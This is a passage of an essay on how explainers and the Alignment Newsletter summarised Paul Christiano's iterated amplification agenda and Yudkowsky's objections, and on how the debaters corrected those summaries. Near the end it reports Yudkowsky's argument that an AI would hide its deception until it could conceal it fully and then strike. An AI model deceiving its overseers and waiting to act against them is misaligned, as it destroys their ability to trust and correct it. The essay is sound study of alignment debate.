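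There is no sign that anyone asked MIRI for a similar check, and Zhu's acknowledgements name neither Yudkowsky nor Soares. This is understandable, because the FAQ sets out to explain Christiano's views, and he read it. But the sceptic's questions also suggest to readers what a critic would worry about. Apparently, no critic from MIRI had a chance to say whether these were the right worries or whether the sceptic gave up on them too easily.

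Although Christiano approved the FAQ, it left room for misunderstanding. Zhu says that the agenda would let people build assistants that "substantially assist" them. A reader objected that Christiano wants something much more ambitious: aligned AI that is at least 90% as efficient as competing unaligned AI at *any* objective. Zhu does say in the same answer that the assistants should be competitive, so the difference is mainly one of emphasis. But it affects how serious Yudkowsky's objections look, because inefficiency is a minor drawback in a helpful assistant but could cause a project to fail if it has to keep up with careless rivals.

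Christiano later reviewed the first third to half of another long account, Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*. Nguyen printed his comments word for word beside the passages they correct. Nguyen wrote the account in about four weeks in the summer of 2019, with no background in machine learning or AI safety, and published it unrevised a year later.

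The comments show how badly a careful reader could misunderstand the available material. Nguyen thought the repeated rounds might take anything from seconds to millennia, but Christiano answered that they should run in parallel with ordinary training and take exactly as long. Nguyen described the ideal outcome as a single AI that improves itself until it is the strongest possible. Christiano expected many separate systems with narrower skills, each about as good as anything developers could train directly with the same data and computing power. Nguyen also attributed to Christiano the view that a corrigible AI must be aligned, and Christiano replied that he didn't really think so, "though I may well have said it".

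Yudkowsky apparently had no such chance to correct the explainers of 2018, except by commenting after they had appeared.

### Yudkowsky's conditional reply

Yudkowsky began his comment on the FAQ by saying that it would help to know how far Christiano endorsed it, and that he didn't want to put a huge amount of effort into arguing until he knew. This was reasonable, since he had already spent part of the memo on a version of the scheme that Christiano did not hold, and critiquing Zhu's mistakes would have wasted more time.

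He then sketched where the disagreement seemed to lie based on the FAQ, and called this kind of sketch "Yet Another Stab At Boiling Down The Disagreement". Despite his reservation, he wrote at length about learning, corrigibility and inspecting an AI's thoughts. Another participant soon pointed him to Zhu's note, which met his condition.

Parts of the comment read like a dialogue in which Yudkowsky has to write both sides. He imagines Christiano agreeing with an objection and adding a "but", and says he isn't sure what would come after it. Later, he answers an imaginary Christiano who defends the scheme, but he expects the real Christiano to reply that the idea is something else.

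Christiano himself replied in detail, and his comments on timing show how easily the two men could talk about different things. Yudkowsky understood the plan to allow only about six months of extra work to get a complicated recursive method working properly. He did not believe this could succeed, and he compared it to the history of generative adversarial networks (GANs). He argued that in a world where Christiano's plan worked, GANs would have worked the first time anyone tried them, and researchers would have made them stable and reliable within six months.

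Christiano answered that GANs more or less *did* work the first time. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said he had the idea over drinks and got it working the same night. Christiano thought their later instability was about what anyone would have predicted on paper, and he would be content if alignment went no worse than GANs had.

These two accounts of GANs are compatible, because Yudkowsky was asking how long it took to make the method dependable, while Christiano's anecdote is about how long it took to get any result. The anecdote doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, but Christiano's next point does. He said his own method wouldn't have to work on the first try, because developers could test it beforehand on many smaller systems whose failure would do no lasting harm. He wanted the extra work to be small compared with the work of scaling up AI, and possible to do alongside it.

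Christiano himself compared alignment to cryptography. Programmers may take a long time to write a library that encrypts messages at any chosen level of security, and the first attempts to scale it up will expose more mistakes. Once it works, they can keep up with faster computers by choosing larger settings, without designing anything new. He hoped alignment would be a clean enough problem to have this kind of solution. He put the chance at more than one in three and thought Yudkowsky put it below one in ten.

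Christiano wrote that even if Yudkowsky had completely persuaded him on this point, he would still have been far from thinking that MIRI's public position was the right response. But he already gave the pessimistic view a significant probability, and he would be more or less convinced if someone showed him that MIRI's position made sense *assuming* that view. This is unusually helpful because it tells critics which argument would change his mind, and none of the three explainers includes anything like it.

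Other parts of the exchange suggest that the two men had trouble following each other. Christiano wrote that he didn't know what Yudkowsky meant by "squiggles", by outlining a boundary, or by "Project Chaos and Software Despair", Yudkowsky's name for the long struggle he expected before the method worked. Christiano also couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had misunderstood his hope of avoiding irreversible failures or was trying to convey a very subtle intuition, but he guessed that Yudkowsky had misunderstood.

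One reader found it hard to tell whether the discussion was helping Christiano and Yudkowsky understand each other. The reader thought they had made some progress, but mostly because Christiano kept rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations. There are far more wrong interpretations than right ones, so ruling them out one at a time is slow, especially when each round takes days. The reader asked why the two had not sat down together for a weekend, or for as many weekends as it took.

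Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued in person before. Another reader answered that a private conversation might be more efficient, but nobody else would be able to follow it. This reader thought the field most needed more people like the two of them, and that a public argument might help produce such people.

### What readers said they learned

The FAQ helped readers understand Christiano. One wrote that it was the first time they felt they had grasped his agenda as a whole rather than in pieces, and that the FAQ was a major reason they eventually came to work on the agenda. Another called it one of the big public steps in clarifying what Christiano was talking about. Some readers were still confused. One could not tell how HCH differed from the amplification step, and Zhu admitted to finding that relationship confusing too.

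LessWrong later held a vote on the best posts of 2018, in which 59 of 430 eligible voters took part. The *2018 Review* lists the FAQ seventh among the 20 posts about AI. The exact place means little, because a typical post received votes from about 17 people and the organisers trusted the overall ranking only to within about ten places. Still, the result suggests that the FAQ had lasting value for some of the site's most committed readers.

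*Embedded Agents*, by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, came first, and Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* came second. A reviewer described one of the nominated posts, apparently *Embedded Agents*, as the friendliest explanation of MIRI's research agenda then available. Readers could therefore learn about MIRI's research from MIRI itself, but neither post explains why iterated amplification would fail.

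No reader in these discussions reports coming to understand MIRI's objections through Cotra, Zhu or Shah. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, since people who express thanks for a FAQ about Christiano will naturally mention him rather than MIRI. The closest testimony is from a reviewer of what seems to be Yudkowsky's memo. The reviewer said the post was perhaps the first real conversation about Christiano's work that they had seen between two people who deeply disagreed, and that Yudkowsky's comments under the FAQ had also been "a big deal" for their learning.

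The direct argument was therefore especially valuable to this reader. Zhu deserves some credit for that, because the FAQ gave Yudkowsky something definite to answer. But readers had to go on to the more than seventy comments to benefit from the argument.

Nguyen was less satisfied, concluding in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* that no existing resource was both easy to understand and complete. Nguyen found Cotra's post and a video by Robert Miles easy to follow but limited in scope and detail. Zhu's FAQ clarified important points but did not set them in the context of the whole agenda. Christiano's own posts could be quite difficult, and a podcast interview with him explained some of the intuitions but was not comprehensive.

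These complaints are about how well the texts explain Christiano's ideas. Nguyen's list of main resources doesn't include the memo or anything else by a critic, so a newcomer who read everything on it would have found several accounts of the proposal but no full statement of the case against it.

### Issue 13: Shah on the case for MIRI's research

One issue of Shah's newsletter recommended Zhu's FAQ on Christiano's approach without summarising it, but did summarise Zhu's companion post, which defends the importance of MIRI's mathematical problems. LessWrong's moderators featured the two posts together.

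As Shah summarises the post, people will have strong incentives to build an AI that repeatedly improves itself. Each time the AI changes its own workings, it might accidentally change its goals too. Before making a change, it therefore needs to prove from reasonable assumptions that the change is good, which Zhu calls "zero-shot reasoning". Thinking very hard and finding no reason against the change isn't enough. An AI this good at reasoning could observe the Earth for one day and then build a spacecraft that lands on Mars. MIRI's work on self-trust and on uncertainty about logical facts would help researchers describe such reasoning precisely.

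This argument is in some tension with the FAQ, which Zhu published at about the same time. In the FAQ, Zhu explains corrigibility as extreme caution and argues that such caution tends to strengthen itself, but in the companion post Zhu argues that reasoning "with extreme caution" isn't good enough. Zhu could reply that the posts are about different stages. The FAQ's cautious assistants can ask their overseers for help, and Zhu expects people to build the self-improving AI only later, in a more peaceful world. But Yudkowsky expected even the early assistants to need powerful and reliable reasoning. A reader who compared the posts could have found support in the companion post for Yudkowsky's doubts about the FAQ's argument.

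Shah disputes the companion post's assumptions. He thinks they describe an AI that maximises a utility function, so that a faulty change would probably give the AI some random new goal. He expects that a bad change to a real system would usually make it worse at its work without making it try to kill everyone, and that the AI would still be competent enough to notice the problem and undo the change. He accepts that this would fail badly if a change drastically altered the AI's behaviour.

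Shah's public example is OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that had begun to beat amateur players at the video game Dota 2. One version of the code had a serious bug, yet the system still learned to beat humans. Shah takes this as a sign that faults tend to lower performance a little and leave the objective intact. Earlier in the same issue, however, he comments that the same bug is "not encouraging for safety".

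Both remarks make sense. The bug did not turn the system against its objective, but the system's success could have kept its developers from noticing that anything was wrong. The second point is closer to MIRI's worry, and Shah doesn't mention it in his reply to Zhu.

Elsewhere in the issue, Shah discusses a mathematical research agenda by Vanessa Kosoy. He says that he mostly ignores scenarios in which people have only one chance to get alignment right, because he considers them unlikely and much less tractable. That is a legitimate way to choose research, and he says openly that it makes Kosoy's agenda hard for him to evaluate. It would also make Yudkowsky's views hard for him to evaluate, since Yudkowsky too fears that people might not get another chance after the first serious failure.

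### Bensinger's correction

A third piece in issue 13 led to a response from MIRI. Garrabrant's post *Optimization Amplifies* answers a natural question about MIRI's mathematical approach: if developers could be 99.99% sure an AI was safe, why would they need mathematicians to worry about the remaining 0.01%?

Garrabrant answers that strong optimization can turn a very unlikely outcome into a nearly certain one. Shah reports the example of drawing numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve. A single draw has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of landing more than four standard deviations above the average, but someone who draws a million times and keeps the largest number is almost certain to get one that high. Similarly, a flaw that random testing would hardly ever reveal could become important once a powerful system searches for it.

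Shah accepted this argument for a superintelligence. But he observed that humans often work against one another and still keep each other in check without deeply understanding how people think. He suggested that people and AIs could perhaps keep up this balance as the AIs gradually became more powerful, though he said he was pretty confused about the question.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied under the LessWrong copy. He read Garrabrant's post as a more explicit statement of an idea from Yudkowsky's dialogues on computer security, that making software safe against clever humans already requires the same kind of approach as making it safe against a superintelligence. The central difference, on this reading, is that failures tend to do much less damage when the attackers are human. Humanity's record of muddling through would then show that its security failures were tolerable, not that its informal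 methods were good.

Shah agreed. He said he had probably been relying on an intuition, which he couldn't yet put into words, that the AI systems people actually deploy won't look like a single agent optimising for particular preferences. Bensinger had replaced one step in the reasoning, and Shah could then say more exactly where he still disagreed with MIRI.

The correction is in the comments, and Shah's original opinion is unchanged in the issue above them. Email subscribers would have missed Bensinger's point unless they also looked at LessWrong. Readers with little time are the least likely to look for corrections, and one grateful reader under the same post, who described themselves as "rather time poor", said the newsletters were very helpful for keeping informed.

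### A summary that both debaters checked

The fullest test of how well Shah could state Yudkowsky's position came more than three years later. In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo about how difficult alignment is in general. Shah summarised Yudkowsky's views, and Yudkowsky corrected him. Because the debate was not about iterated amplification, it can't show whether Shah described the memo well.

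On 6 November 2021, Shah emailed his draft to both men and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. He noted that a conversation is much harder to summarise accurately than a paper or blog post. Both replied the same day. The revised summary came out in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), and MIRI then published the emails in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* in March 2022.

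| Subject | Shah's draft | Objection | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the argument | Yudkowsky's main argument | Yudkowsky had tailored it to Ngo's questions and never called it his main argument | His argument in this dialogue |
| When to expect catastrophe | Unless people find a way to constrain the goals that an AI's plans serve | Yudkowsky doesn't think in these terms or want to rule out other kinds of solution | By default |
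| AI that does alignment research | Plausible but unlikely, because narrow AI will probably not become good enough | Yudkowsky finds it implausible, because work that powerful makes an AI dangerous however it does the work | An AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already |
| AI that states plans but doesn't carry them out | Perhaps an improvement, but not a big one | Yudkowsky sees no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world | The plan itself is risky |
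| What Ngo wants to build | Narrow AI, which could save the world but not destroy it | Ngo meant any AI below a world-destroying level, and thinks people might well use narrow AI destructively | AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency |

Yudkowsky's first two corrections make his view less sweeping than it was in the draft, by removing the claims that this is his central argument and that only one kind of solution could work. The next two make it more pessimistic, by removing concessions he hadn't meant to make. So a summariser who leaned against Yudkowsky, as Shah said he did, could make his view sound too strong in one place and too weak in another.

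The correction about alignment research matters most because the two versions call for different replies, even though they reach roughly the same conclusion. In the draft, Yudkowsky rejects using weak AI for this research because it won't be good enough, and Ngo could answer that by pointing to steady progress. Yudkowsky's actual reason is that the task is dangerous at the level where it becomes useful, so progress would make matters worse. He compared asking for a safely weak AI that does such strong work to asking for "nonwet water".

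Shah had some excuse for the word "plausible", because Yudkowsky had said in the debate that this was among the more plausible miracles anyone could specify in advance. Shah recognised that it was still a miracle. But his phrase gave the wrong impression, even though he was summarising honestly and using Yudkowsky's own word.

Shah also asked Yudkowsky whether the argument was one of several independent reasons for pessimism or one whose refutation would make a big difference to his overall view. He asked for the main argument, if there was one. If Yudkowsky couldn't say, Shah would write only that this was Yudkowsky's argument in that dialogue. The newsletter uses that wording, which is accurate but doesn't tell readers how much Yudkowsky's pessimism would change if Ngo were right.

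In the published version, Yudkowsky states his argument, Ngo responds, and Yudkowsky answers the responses before Shah gives an opinion. In Issue 7, only Christiano's reply followed each of Yudkowsky's objections. The later arrangement gives readers a much better idea of why Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied, although the debate also gave Shah answers from Yudkowsky that weren't in the memo.

Shah kept some of the draft's framing in his opinion. He now asks whether "non-scary" AI, rather than "narrow" AI, could do better alignment research, which fits the corrected argument. But he still traces the disagreement to whether simple heuristics improve gradually or are suddenly replaced by real planning. That question is relevant to Yudkowsky's separate claim that long lists of shallow heuristics probably can't produce plans that change the world. It doesn't address the claim that an AI able to do the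 work would be dangerous however it had developed.

### Why MIRI's side was hard to summarise

A few hours after commenting on the draft, Yudkowsky offered Shah a general explanation of why other people were more optimistic. He thought they described their plans so abstractly that the plans' properties could change from one question to the next. A defender may imagine a helpful AI handing people complete instructions for advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint about a proof when asked how safe it is. Yudkowsky thought that describing a single AI in detail would show that what makes it good in one respect makes it bad in another.

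This applies the memo's demand for a consistent setting of the variables to the whole field. It is also a fair warning to anyone who writes a FAQ, because the writer can assume a different system in each answer without saying so. But one detailed example that fails doesn't prove that every version of a plan will, and Yudkowsky allowed that his impression might partly reflect a wider decline in concrete thinking.

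Ngo had nearly the opposite complaint. Yudkowsky's case depended on an abstract idea of "consequentialism", roughly, reasoning that chooses actions by their expected results. "You have the abstraction in your head, and I don't," Ngo told him. Since a full explanation would be difficult, Ngo asked for impressive predictions that people had made in advance using the idea, to help tell whether it was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, like asking Newton for a valuable object that calculus had produced, as if calculus were alchemy. He argued that the proper question is how anyone knows that the abstraction fits the case at hand.

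Ngo accepted the point about calculus but replied that its application to mechanics is so clearly defined that this sort of confusion can hardly arise. His reply seems fair, and it makes the 2018 explainers' failings easier to excuse. If Ngo could not get a definition he found clear after a long debate with Yudkowsky, an outside writer with a few hundred words was unlikely to supply one.

The same issue of the newsletter also covers a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether AI progress will be smooth or sudden. Yudkowsky argues, for instance, that an AI that could hide only 95% of its deception would not try to deceive anyone, and would strike only once it could hide all of it. Christiano thinks people will probably build poor versions of useful systems before good ones, and that the systems should improve fairly steadily.

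The two men seemed to Shah to be "mostly talking past each other", so he listed each one's ideas separately and left out the passages where they tried to answer each other. He believed all the ideas on both lists to some degree and wasn't sure that either man would strongly reject any of them. He wrote that they presumably disagreed about other claims that neither had yet made explicit.
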